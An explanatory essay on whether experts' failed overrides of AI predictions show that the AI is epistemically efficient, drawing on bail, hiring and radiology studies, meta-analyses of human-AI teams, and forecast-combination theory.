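# Why failed expert overrides do not show that an AI system is epistemically efficient

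## Epistemic efficiency and the inference from failed overrides

Doctors, judges and recruiters now use an AI system's predictions in deciding many cases. A bail judge reads a defendant's risk score, and a radiologist sees a model's estimate of the probability of disease next to the X-ray. The person usually makes the final decision and can override the AI by replacing or changing its prediction or recommendation. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act lists the ability to "disregard, override or reverse the output" among the powers of people who oversee high-risk systems.

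Researchers have often checked whether letting experts override an AI helps, by comparing the final decisions with the ones the AI alone would have produced. Quite often the overrides leave accuracy unchanged or lower it. Writers on AI safety would call the AI epistemically efficient if the experts knew nothing useful that it had missed. The results don't show that the AI has this property, partly because of what the term means and partly because of what the studies measure.

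### Errors that an observer cannot predict

*Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article by the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, defines an agent as epistemically efficient relative to an observer, within a domain, if the observer cannot predict the direction of its errors. (Instrumental efficiency is a separate property, the equivalent for strategies.) Yudkowsky's example is a superintelligent AI that estimates the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. An observer should not expect the estimate to be exact, but also should not believe they know in advance that it will be 10% too high, because any reasoning that led them to that conclusion would also be available to the AI.

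Efficiency therefore differs from accuracy. Suppose a program that values houses typically misses the sale price by 20%, and you can't predict whether its next estimate will be too high or too low. That program is efficient relative to you. Another program always estimates 2% too low. You can predict that error and correct it by adding about 2%, so the second program is inefficient relative to you even though it is more accurate.

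Many AI systems produce a probability or a yes-or-no recommendation instead of a quantity, so predicting the "direction" of their errors means something slightly different. If a model puts a group of patients at 20% risk of falling ill, and a nurse can pick out a subgroup who will fall ill more often than that, she can predict that the model underestimates the subgroup's risk. A recommendation to release a defendant can be wrong in only one way, so predicting such errors well enough to act on them means picking out recommendations that are more likely wrong than right.

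The article's main analogy is the efficient markets hypothesis, as applied to short-term prices of heavily traded assets. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who claims to be able to repeatedly predict 10% price changes in S&P 500 companies over a month is mistaken. Prices can be wrong, and sharp corrections happen, but no one can reliably predict beforehand which way a correction will go.

Market prices can also be efficient relative to one observer and inefficient relative to another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from 2026, relays a start-up founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The post mentions no public verification of the claim. If it is true, prices that most Kalshi customers could not beat were inefficient relative to his program. The founder also conceded that he couldn't repeat the result,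 because his AI had already taken the easy money.

That concession points to a flaw in the analogy. A trader who spots a mispriced asset can profit from it, and the trade pushes the price toward the right value. When a doctor notices that a hospital's risk model underrates certain patients' risk and overrides it, the override doesn't change the model's next output. In a similar example from Arbital, many traders may know for years that a company is making a mistake, but the mistake persists because they can't make money by correcting it. We are right to be suspicious of someone who claims to beat the stock market, but being equally suspicious of someone who claims to beat an AI model requires a different justification.

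Even for markets, people read too much into the fact that prices are hard to beat. In an exchange with Burton Malkiel covered by Knowledge at Wharton, the economist Richard Thaler accused defenders of efficient markets of a logical fallacy. He distinguished the idea that there is no free lunch, meaning that prices aren't predictable and easy money is rare, from the idea that the price is right, meaning that it reflects what the asset is really worth. Thaler largely accepted the first idea but denied that it makes the price right. Epistemic efficiency is a claim of the no-free-lunch kind, so an AI can have it and still be badly wrong.

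### Four accuracies

Any study of overrides involves four accuracies:

- **AI alone**: the accuracy you would get by following the AI in every case.
- **Person alone**: the accuracy of the person's own judgments, without the AI.
- **Person with AI**: the accuracy of the final decisions, after the person has looked at the AI's output and overridden it where they saw fit.
- **Optimal combination**: the accuracy of the best possible rule for turning the person's judgment and the AI's prediction into one answer.

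An override study usually measures the accuracy of the human, the AI and the team. Complementarity, in which human and AI together are more accurate than either alone, is usually defined by the same three quantities. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), for instance, defines it from their errors. That definition doesn't include the accuracy of the optimal combination of human and AI judgments, which researchers have to estimate because no participant was following the best rule for combining them.

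Efficiency depends on that fourth number. If the optimal combination is more accurate than the best use of the AI's prediction alone, then the person's judgments contain information that predicts the AI's errors. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, similarly define the value of information as the gain to an ideally rational user, regardless of how well the actual person uses it.

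An expert who predicts much less accurately than an AI when working alone can still have information that would improve the AI's predictions. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. An outcome is the sum of two quantities plus some noise. The algorithm has access to only one of the quantities and uses it perfectly. The expert can observe both, but she registers only whether each is positive or negative, and she is erratic. Under quite ordinary assumptions, the algorithm is much more accurate than she is. Her guess still carries information about the quantity the algorithm lacks, so a rule that combined her guess with the algorithm's prediction would beat the algorithm alone.

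The performance of people working with the AI doesn't settle the question either. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed published experiments by estimating what a perfectly rational decision-maker could have achieved by choosing, case by case, between the human's answer and the AI's. In one experiment, participants had to spot deceptive hotel reviews, and people with AI help did worse than the AI alone. The rational decision-maker barely improved on the AI, so the human judgments could add little. In another, on multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, people with AI help beat both the AI and the unaided humans. A complementarity study would count that as a success, but the teams had captured only a small part of the available gain.

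These estimates are rough. The main analysis treats the observed data as if they matched the true distribution exactly, which tends to overstate how well the rational decision-maker would do, although Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious method supported the same conclusions. Their rational decision-maker also has to pick one of the two answers, and a blend of the two might do better still. Even so, in the hotel-review experiment the conclusion that the AI is efficient looks close to correct. The evidence for it is the estimate of the best achievable result, since the fact that people with AI help did worse would have been just as consistent with a very different situation.

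### The inference and its weak premise

Set out in steps, the inference runs like this:

1. The experts' overrides did not improve accuracy.
2. If the experts could predict the direction of the AI's errors, their overrides would have improved accuracy.
3. So the experts cannot predict the direction of the AI's errors, and the AI is epistemically efficient relative to them.

The argument is valid, but step 2 is doubtful because it assumes that people use their knowledge well. To improve a decision, an expert has to notice that she knows something relevant to the case, judge how much of it the AI's prediction already reflects, and adjust the prediction by the right amount. She also has to leave the prediction alone when she has nothing to add. She can fail at any of these tasks even when she has all the relevant knowledge.

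For example, suppose an AI makes recommendations in 1,000 cases and gets 850 right. An expert overrides 100 of them, correcting 50 errors and replacing 50 correct answers with wrong ones. Final accuracy is 85%, the same as the AI's alone, and the researchers report that overrides added nothing.

She was confident in 40 of the 100 overrides, and the AI was wrong in 30 of those. In the other 60 she had only a vague unease, and the AI was wrong in 20. If she had overridden the AI only when confident, she would have fixed 30 errors and caused 10, for an accuracy of 87%. So she could predict some of the AI's errors rather well, but she lost the benefit by also acting on her unease, which fixed 20 errors and caused 40.

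The expert in the example knew when she was confident, and in those cases she was usually right. A total over all her overrides hides this, whether "cannot predict" refers to what she can do in practice, unaided, or to what a statistician could extract from her full record. There is some reason to prefer the first reading, since her judgments may contain a signal that only the statistician could find, and it would be a bit odd to credit her with a prediction she could never have made. But even on that reading, her failure to beat the AI overall doesn't show that it is efficient relative to her, because she could tell without a statistician which overrides she was confident in.

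Real experts do seem to make mistakes of this sort. The evidence that algorithmic recommendations help people is mixed, and they sometimes make people less accurate, despite the common expectation, described in *The Value of Context* (2024), that human decisions guided by an algorithm should in principle beat either one alone. The latest version of *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), bears on step 2. In their experiment with professional radiologists, contextual information, meaning facts about the case that the AI did not have, improved performance, but AI predictions did not improve it on average. The researchers attribute the missing benefit from the AI to errors in how the radiologists updated their beliefs: they gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information.

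Failed overrides are still some evidence of efficiency. How much depends on how often experts who can predict an AI's errors would fail to improve on it anyway. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a group of experts can predict the AI's errors, and that experts who can't will always fail to improve on it. If experts who can would still fail in 80% of studies, one failure raises the probability of efficiency from 50% to only about 56%. If they would fail in just 5% of studies, it rises to about 95%. Professional traders, who have their own money at stake and get quick feedback, may be near the 5% case. The radiologists' errors suggest that experts working with an unfamiliar AI could be much closer to 80%.

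Successful overrides are far more informative than failed ones. An override that raises accuracy is a correct prediction about the direction of the AI's error, so people who reliably improve on the AI show that it isn't efficient relative to them. The improvement has to be reliable because luck can produce a good run. In the same Knowledge at Wharton piece, Malkiel gives the example of the best funds of 1998 and 1999, which did three times as well as the S&P 500 and then three times worse in 2000 and 2001.

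Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who worked with the same algorithm. They compared each judge's record with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look less accurate merely for being more lenient. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and about 10% did better. The algorithm is therefore not efficient relative to that 10%. The result does not show whether it is efficient relative to the other judges, who may have no useful information or may have useful information but use it badly.

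### Three claims that people run together

People tend to restate a result about failed overrides in stronger terms. "These experts did not improve on the AI" becomes "no one could improve on the AI", and then "the AI makes the best use of its inputs".

Failed overrides show only that particular experts, working under particular conditions, did not improve on the AI. That can be enough for a practical decision. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, discusses recruiters whose interventions lowered a good AI's accuracy from 85% to 74%, and concludes that "we should remove them from simple prediction tasks like this". This is reasonable advice if the only choice is between the AI alone and recruiters who override it as they please. But the drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the recruiters noticed anything that a better procedure could have used. It therefore doesn't settle whether human judgment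 can improve the best algorithm that is feasible to deploy, which *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues is often the relevant question for automation.

The claim that no one could improve on the AI covers every possible observer, so a study of a few experts is far from enough to establish it. Suppose only one in ten of the bail judges can beat the algorithm. About a third of the time, a researcher who picks ten judges at random will miss all the judges who can beat it. Every judge in her study would then fail, even though other judges could do better than the algorithm.

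Whether an AI makes the best use of its inputs depends on the AI and its data, and an AI can do so without being efficient, or be efficient without doing so. A model might extract all the useful information from a patient's electronic record and still be inefficient relative to the doctor who has just talked to the patient. Alur and colleagues found signs of this in an emergency department, where physicians' decisions to admit or discharge patients with gastrointestinal bleeding reflected information that a standard risk score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate than those decisions. Conversely, a model that reads X-rays might fail to use information in a pattern of pixels too faint for any human to see. No radiologist could predict the resulting errors, so the model could be efficient relative to all of them, even though a better model trained on the same images would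 outperform it.

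## What studies of overrides have measured

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, yielding 370 comparisons. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of the comparisons involve people who could override it.

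On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, with a pooled effect size (Hedges' g) of -0.23. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Researchers use it to pool experiments that scored performance differently. If the standard deviation of participants' accuracy were 10 percentage points, a g of -0.23 would be a shortfall of 2.3 points.

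People and AI working together did better than either alone when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = -0.54, or 5.4 points on the same scale). The second figure matters most for efficiency because it compares working together with simply following the AI. People in those experiments still did much better with the AI than without it, so they were taking a lot of its advice, but rejecting the rest lowered their performance.

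Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which both patterns appeared. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

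People who are less accurate than the AI are also at a disadvantage when they override it. A review is either real or fake, so if their errors were unrelated to the AI's, the AI would be right in about two thirds of the cases where they disagreed. Overriding it in an arbitrary selection of those cases will lower accuracy. To improve accuracy, people would have to override it mostly in the cases where it is wrong, which is much harder than being right about some of those cases.

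### Later evidence

Most of the experiments behind the 2024 figures predate today's language models, and many used simple classifiers, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out. The results also varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that about 98% of the variation between effect sizes reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular setting.

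The same team has since repeated the exercise for generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text, images or code). In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Only 171 of them included a measurement of the AI working alone, and in those the shortfall against the better party was g = -0.35. The margin of error overlaps with the earlier one, so it isn't clear that the shortfall has grown.

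The new figure warrants some caution. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The outcomes include speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, and someone who writes a story with a chatbot isn't really overriding a prediction. But the pattern also appears in tasks closer to prediction. Margondai and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, doctors without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%.

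Perhaps the most important weakness of the older experiments is that participants had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only ten of the 74 papers had a condition with feedback. In those conditions, people working with AI did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). In the other conditions they did slightly worse (g = -0.17), although neither estimate was clearly different from zero. No study compared the same task with and without feedback, so something else about the ten papers might explain the difference.

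If feedback does help, many of the failures are evidence about people who were new to the AI. An observer who can't predict a system's errors after 30 trials without feedback might be able to after a year of seeing how its predictions turned out.

### Judges and hiring managers

Field studies avoid part of this problem because they follow professionals at their ordinary jobs. The bail study by Angelova and colleagues covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The study's simple algorithm adds up points for things like a defendant's age at first arrest and prior convictions, converts them into scores from 1 to 6, and recommends release or detention.

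The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained. Among the defendants they released, the rate of misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested for a new offence) was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same share of defendants to release. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same share at random.

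Hiring managers seem to have had similar trouble. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. An algorithm graded each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire against the grade. The study judged hires mainly by how long they stayed, because the firms paid for several weeks of training and half of all workers left within 99 days. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 25%.

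Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a lower grade while someone with a higher grade went unhired. Across 445 managers, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with hires staying about 6% less time, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm, while Hoffman and colleagues mainly compared hiring managers who made many exceptions with those who made few. The hiring result therefore leaves open the possibility that a few well-chosen exceptions are better than none. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers make exceptions because of bias or error as well as superior information.

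### What an average can hide

The average loss in the bail study was 2.4 points, but 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Luck alone doesn't seem to explain their success. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves, after allowing for noise. They also divided the judges into two groups by likely skill. The stronger group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, and the weaker group's was 3.5 points higher.

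The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, while experience, gender and political affiliation made no clear difference. The researchers conclude that the better judges made better use of contextual information. Most estimates for individual judges are too noisy to show which ones should keep the power to override.

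The size of the minority of judges who do at least as well as the algorithm also depends on which algorithm they are compared with. When Angelova and colleagues built a more sophisticated machine-learning model from the same inputs, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%. Both figures have a standard error of about 6 points, so the size of the minority is uncertain in either case.

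An average can hide differences between kinds of case as well as between people. Angelova and colleagues studied what judges did after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. When all of a judge's overrides are counted together, those made in reaction to an earlier case can cancel out any based on something she noticed about the defendant.

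A judge with no information about defendants would do about as well as a random rule. If the defendants a judge releases reliably offend more than the ones she detains, she is doing worse than chance, and her decisions carry information about risk that she is using backwards. A statistician with her record could in principle treat her overrides as a reason to adjust the risk estimate in the opposite direction. So the study's worse-than-chance results, if they aren't artefacts of measurement, are poor evidence that the judges' decisions contain nothing the algorithm lacks.

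### Outcomes that nobody observes

Overrides are hard to evaluate because people's decisions determine which outcomes researchers can observe, a problem known as selective labels. For example, a defendant who stays in jail can't miss a court date, so no one finds out whether the algorithm was right to recommend releasing him.

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, 20 of whom would offend if released. A judge detains ten of the 100, and six of those ten would have offended, compared with about two in a random ten. Of the 90 she releases, 14 offend, or just under 16%. Outcomes are known only for those 90, so a researcher who scores the algorithm on known outcomes will also give it 16% instead of its true rate of 20%, and the judge's overrides will seem to have achieved nothing.

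In this example the bias favours the conclusion that the AI is efficient, and it grows the more the judge knows. But the bias can also favour the judge. If none of the ten defendants she detained would have offended, the algorithm's score would be 22%, which is worse than its true rate and would hide her mistake. A cruder method, which assumes that no detained defendant would have offended, always makes overrides toward detention look worse. In the first example it would give the algorithm a rate of 14% and the judge 16%, so her well-chosen detentions would look like a mistake.

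Angelova and colleagues dealt with this by relying on the court's practice of assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases show how such defendants behave when free. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate what would happen if every such defendant were released. Several versions of this estimate gave similar answers, but the comparison between judges and the algorithm depends on having such an estimate. When they instead assumed either that all of the detained defendants would have offended or that none would, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

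The hiring study has the same gap, since no one knows how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Hoffman and colleagues partly addressed it by comparing applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later with those hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that estimate is noisy. Passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows roughly 12% longer. This is decent evidence against the exceptions. However, the managers eventually hired these applicants, who may have been better than the ones they never hired, so the comparison could make the exceptions look worse than they were.

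The firms' records also left out job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overridden the test when he had actually followed it. If this happened mostly at unattractive workplaces, where people also tend to quit, it would make overrides look bad. Hoffman and colleagues found the same result when they kept only applicant pools with at least as many greens as hires, where such false overrides are less likely.

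### Overrides with other goals

People may also override an AI to pursue a goal other than the outcome researchers are scoring. A manager might hire someone she correctly expects to leave early because she also expects that person to work faster. If researchers score only length of stay, they count her decision as an error even though her prediction was right. When such goals lower the measured accuracy of overrides, the results understate what people know and make the AI look closer to epistemically efficient than it is.

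Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about 62,000 workers at six of the firms. Among these workers, those hired by managers who made more exceptions were not noticeably more productive, so the managers were probably not deliberately accepting shorter tenure in exchange for faster work. They could still have cared about other things that the firms did not record.

Bail decisions are unusually easy to compare with an algorithm's because the law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues still checked whether judges might be giving more weight to serious crimes than to missed court dates. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before. A similar comparison would be much harder to interpret in sentencing, where judges may legitimately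 pursue several aims.

A judge's greater caution could make her overrides look too good, since if she detains more people, she will see less misconduct among the defendants she releases. The comparison at equal release rates guards against this.

Career concerns can also affect whether judges override recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, which Albright explains by saying that recommendations change the repercussions judges face for certain decisions. If following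 the algorithm partly protects a judge from blame when a decision turns out badly, she may follow a recommendation even when she has good reason to think it mistaken. A study of her overrides would then miss some of what she knows.

### Overrides that change the outcome

Overrides are hardest to score when the person's decision affects the outcome they are trying to predict. Suppose a model rates a patient as low risk, and a doctor disagrees and starts treatment. If the treatment works, the patient stays well. The outcome then matches the model's rating, and the override looks like a false alarm, even though the doctor may have correctly predicted what would have happened without treatment. A hospital that scored overrides this way would often count its best doctors as wrong.

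In bail decisions, the effect can instead make the judge look more accurate. A judge who releases someone the algorithm would have detained can also order drug treatment or supervision. If those measures keep the defendant out of trouble, the override looks like a correct prediction, although the algorithm may have been right about how the defendant would have behaved without them. The better judges in the bail study were about 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and about 13 points more likely to order supervision.

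Some of their advantage over the algorithm may therefore come from managing risk well rather than predicting it well. This weakens the case that the algorithm is inefficient relative to them, but doesn't eliminate it, because the algorithm also lacks their knowledge of which defendants treatment would help. To separate risk management from prediction, researchers would need to compare similar defendants released with and without the conditions, or ask judges to record a prediction before they decide.

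## The best possible combination of a human and an AI judgment

Even if researchers could score every override perfectly, they would still have to estimate how accurate the best combination of human and AI judgment would be. Forecasters faced the same problem decades ago when they tried to combine two predictions of one quantity into the best single answer, and much of what follows comes from their work.

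### What a judgment is worth

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give a formula for the value of information, the gain to an ideal user. Call the outcome Y, and let S stand for anything you might learn before deciding: the AI's prediction (A), the person's judgment (H), or both. You also need a loss, which is a number for how bad each decision turns out to be. The value of S is then

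v(S) = lowest expected loss without S − lowest expected loss with S

If your lowest possible average squared error in pricing houses is 100 with no information and 30 with the AI's valuations, then v(A) is 70. Information never has negative value, because an ideal user can always ignore it.

The added value of the human judgment is v(H,A) − v(A), the further reduction in error for someone who already makes the best use of the AI's prediction. If adding an estate agent's guesses to the AI's valuations would reduce the error from 30 to 27, the guesses add 3. The added value can't be negative either, for the same reason.

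Real people can easily make things worse, of course. Amin and colleagues prove an identity for how much an AI helps a person, and with the roles swapped it becomes:

improvement over the AI = added value of the human judgment − cost of misuse

The improvement from overrides, measured against the best use of the AI's prediction alone, equals the value the person's judgment could add minus the loss from misuse. If errors are squared, the loss from misuse is the average squared gap between the person's final answers and those of an ideal user who has both judgments. When overrides fail, the improvement is zero or negative, so the added value was no greater than the loss from misuse. The added value could have been zero, or it could have been large and the loss from misuse larger.

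A judgment can even be worthless alone but valuable in combination with another. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and they make their mistakes independently. A patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease given one flag alone and an 83% chance given two. If doctors treat only above, say, 50%, one flag alone would never change a decision, so v(A) and v(H) are both zero. The two judgments together are worth a lot because two flags would lead to treatment.

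The value of a judgment also depends on the loss assigned to each mistake. In an example from Guo and colleagues, getting caught in the rain without an umbrella is a loss of 100, and carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 50. With those losses, you should take an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one third. If the AI's forecast is 60% and your neighbour has good reason to think the chance is 80%, she can improve the forecast but not your decision, because you would take the umbrella either way.

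Guo and colleagues estimated some of these values from real data. In a study of deepfake videos, the AI's predictions held about 65% of the value of all the available information, and unaided people's judgments held about 15%. The judgments of people who had seen the AI's predictions held about 30%, less than half the value of the AI's predictions alone. These figures don't show how much value human judgments would add to the AI's predictions, because the 15% may overlap with the 65%. For chest X-rays, they estimated this added value directly. They used five AI models to predict the results of heart-related blood tests, and radiologists' written reports added information to all five.

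### Efficiency as an equation

With this notation, an AI is epistemically efficient relative to a person if

E[Y | A, H] = A

The left side is the average outcome across cases in which the AI predicted A and the person judged H. The equation requires that average to equal A for every combination of A and H. If it doesn't, the AI's predictions are too high or too low on average in some group of cases that you could identify from the two judgments.

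For a yes-or-no outcome, Y is 1 or 0 and A is a probability. The AI then has to be calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. H also has to add no information about Y once you know A, unlike the judgment of the nurse who could pick out a higher-risk subgroup.

An AI can fail the calibration requirement even if the human judgment adds nothing. The program that always values houses 2% too low violates the equation, but an estate agent's judgment might still have no added value, because the best use of the program's valuations already includes the 2% correction. When the loss is squared error, the AI is efficient exactly when it is calibrated in this sense and the human judgment has no added value.

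Recalibrating one forecaster's predictions can improve accuracy more than adding a second forecaster's. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared forecasts by people and by OpenAI's GPT-5 models of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The people were more accurate. Recalibrating their forecasts halved the mean squared error, from 0.0104 to 0.0052. Adding the AI forecasts by a deliberately cautious rule lowered it only to 0.0051. A researcher who skipped the recalibration might have credited the AI with much of the improvement.

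Whether the equation holds also depends on what H includes. An expert's yes-or-no answers might add nothing to the AI's prediction even though her confidence in them would add a great deal. The equation would then hold if H included only her answers, but fail if H also included her confidence.

### Weighting two estimates

The classic rule for merging two forecasts comes from Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*. Suppose the AI and the person both estimate some quantity, and neither is too high or too low on average. Their errors have standard deviations sA and sH, and the correlation between the errors is r. If you give the human estimate a weight of w and the AI's estimate a weight of 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

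w²·sH² + (1 − w)²·sA² + 2w(1 − w)·r·sA·sH

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Its slope is 2w·sH² − 2(1 − w)·sA² + 2(1 − 2w)·r·sA·sH, and the lowest point is where the slope is zero. Solving for w gives the best human weight:

w = (sA² − r·sA·sH) / (sA² + sH² − 2r·sA·sH)

Suppose an AI values houses with a standard error of $10,000 and an expert with one of $20,000. In units of $10,000, sA is 1 and sH is 2. If their errors are uncorrelated, the best weight for the expert's estimate is 1/5, or 0.2, which reduces the error variance from the AI's 1 to 0.8. But if she simply averages the two estimates, giving her own a weight of 0.5, the variance rises to 1.25. The variance curve is symmetrical around its lowest point, so a weight of 0.4 gives the same variance as the AI alone, and any higher weight gives a larger one.

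This expert knows enough to cut the AI's error variance by a fifth, but she increases it by a quarter because she combines her judgment with the AI's in a way that many people would consider fair. In the identity above, the added value of her judgment is 0.2 and the loss from misuse is 0.45. A researcher who saw only her final estimates would report that her adjustments had failed.

The best weight changes a lot if the errors are correlated. The AI's accuracy and the expert's accuracy each stay the same across the rows of this table, and following the AI alone always gives a variance of 1.

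| Error correlation (r) | Best human weight | Variance at the best weight | Variance at a weight of 0.2 | Variance at a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 1.31 | 2.05 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the expert's estimate is zero, so any adjustment toward it makes the result less accurate. If she wrongly assumed that her errors were independent of the AI's, she would give her estimate a weight of 0.2 and raise the combined estimate's error variance to 1.12.

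The weight is zero only when r equals sA/sH. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) describes a case where this happens, in which the worse forecast is the better forecast plus unrelated noise. An expert would produce such a forecast if she adjusted the AI's valuation according to her mood, or if she saw only part of what the AI saw and the AI had made full use of all of its information.

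A correlation of 0.5 doesn't guarantee that the expert offers a useful second opinion. It has to be compared with sA/sH, which falls as the expert gets less accurate. If her standard error were four times the AI's, her estimates would be redundant at a correlation of 0.25.

When the AI's and the expert's errors have a correlation of 0.8, the best weight on the expert's estimate is negative. Suppose the AI values a house at $300,000 and the expert values it at $315,000. The best estimate would be $303,000 if their errors were uncorrelated and $300,000 if the correlation were 0.5. At 0.8 it is $295,000, which is further from the expert's figure than the AI's is. Radchenko and colleagues explain that when two forecasts tend to miss in the same direction and one misses by more, the gap between them shows which way to correct. If the expert's figure is above the AI's, both are probably too high.

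So the human judgment still carries information when its best weight is negative. In this example, using it lowers the variance to 0.8, the same as with uncorrelated errors. As with the bail judges who did worse than chance, a statistician who had the expert's record could use that information more easily than the expert could.

Forecasters usually replace negative weights with zero. Radchenko and colleagues find that this often helps, because weights estimated from limited data are unreliable, but that zero is an arbitrary cutoff. Using the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, they found that relaxing the cutoff even slightly could improve accuracy by more than 10%. At least some of the information in negative weights therefore seems usable.

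The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* give another way to find the weight, which is to fit a straight line to past cases that predicts the AI's error (Y − A) from the disagreement between the expert and the AI (H − A). The slope is the human weight. This method makes the connection with efficiency easier to see. When the expert is above the AI, a positive slope means the AI tends to be too low, and a negative slope means it tends to be too high. If the slope is zero, the line does not predict the direction of the AI's error.

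### When a weight of zero means efficiency

The Bates and Granger rule assumes that both estimates are unbiased and that the weights add up to one. According to the 2022 review *Forecast combinations*, in 1984 Granger and Ramanathan recommended dropping the second assumption and adding a constant, which lets the rule correct biased estimates too. For an efficient AI, the constant would be zero, the AI's weight one and the human's weight zero.

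Economists say that one forecast "encompasses" another when the best combination of the two gives the first a weight of one and the second a weight of zero. *Forecast Encompassing Tests for the Expected Shortfall* (2019) gives a formal definition along these lines. The idea also works for yes-or-no outcomes. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) puts forecasts from a new model and a standard one into the same regression and checks whether the standard one still helps to predict recessions. In most of the comparisons, the standard forecast's coefficient was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it added little or nothing. You could run the same regression with an AI's predictions in place of the new model's and a doctor's judgments in place of the standard one's.

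Encompassing in this simple form is a bit weaker than efficiency. A fixed weight captures only the average relationship between two forecasts, so the expert's weight can be zero even if her high estimates are informative and her low ones misleading. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) similarly argues that even an optimally weighted time-series forecast can be improved if something known beforehand predicts its errors.

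The best weights also depend on the loss function. According to the same review, when overestimates are worse than underestimates, or the reverse, the best weights can be quite different from the ones that minimise squared error. One forecast can therefore encompass another under one loss function but not under another.

### The role of independent errors

If the expert's errors are uncorrelated with the AI's, giving her judgment some weight can always improve the estimate. Her best weight is sA²/(sA² + sH²), where sA and sH are the AI's and the expert's standard errors, and this is above zero however inaccurate she is. But the gain can be small. If her standard error is ten times the AI's, her best weight is about 1%, and using it lowers the error variance by about 1%. To get that gain by overriding the AI, she would have to move its estimate only about 1% of the way toward her own.

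Fully independent errors are probably rare. If a house sells for an unusually high price because two buyers got into a bidding war, the AI's and the expert's estimates will both be too low, even if they looked at different evidence. Anything that neither could have foreseen pushes their errors in the same direction, so a positive correlation between their errors does not prove that they relied on the same evidence.

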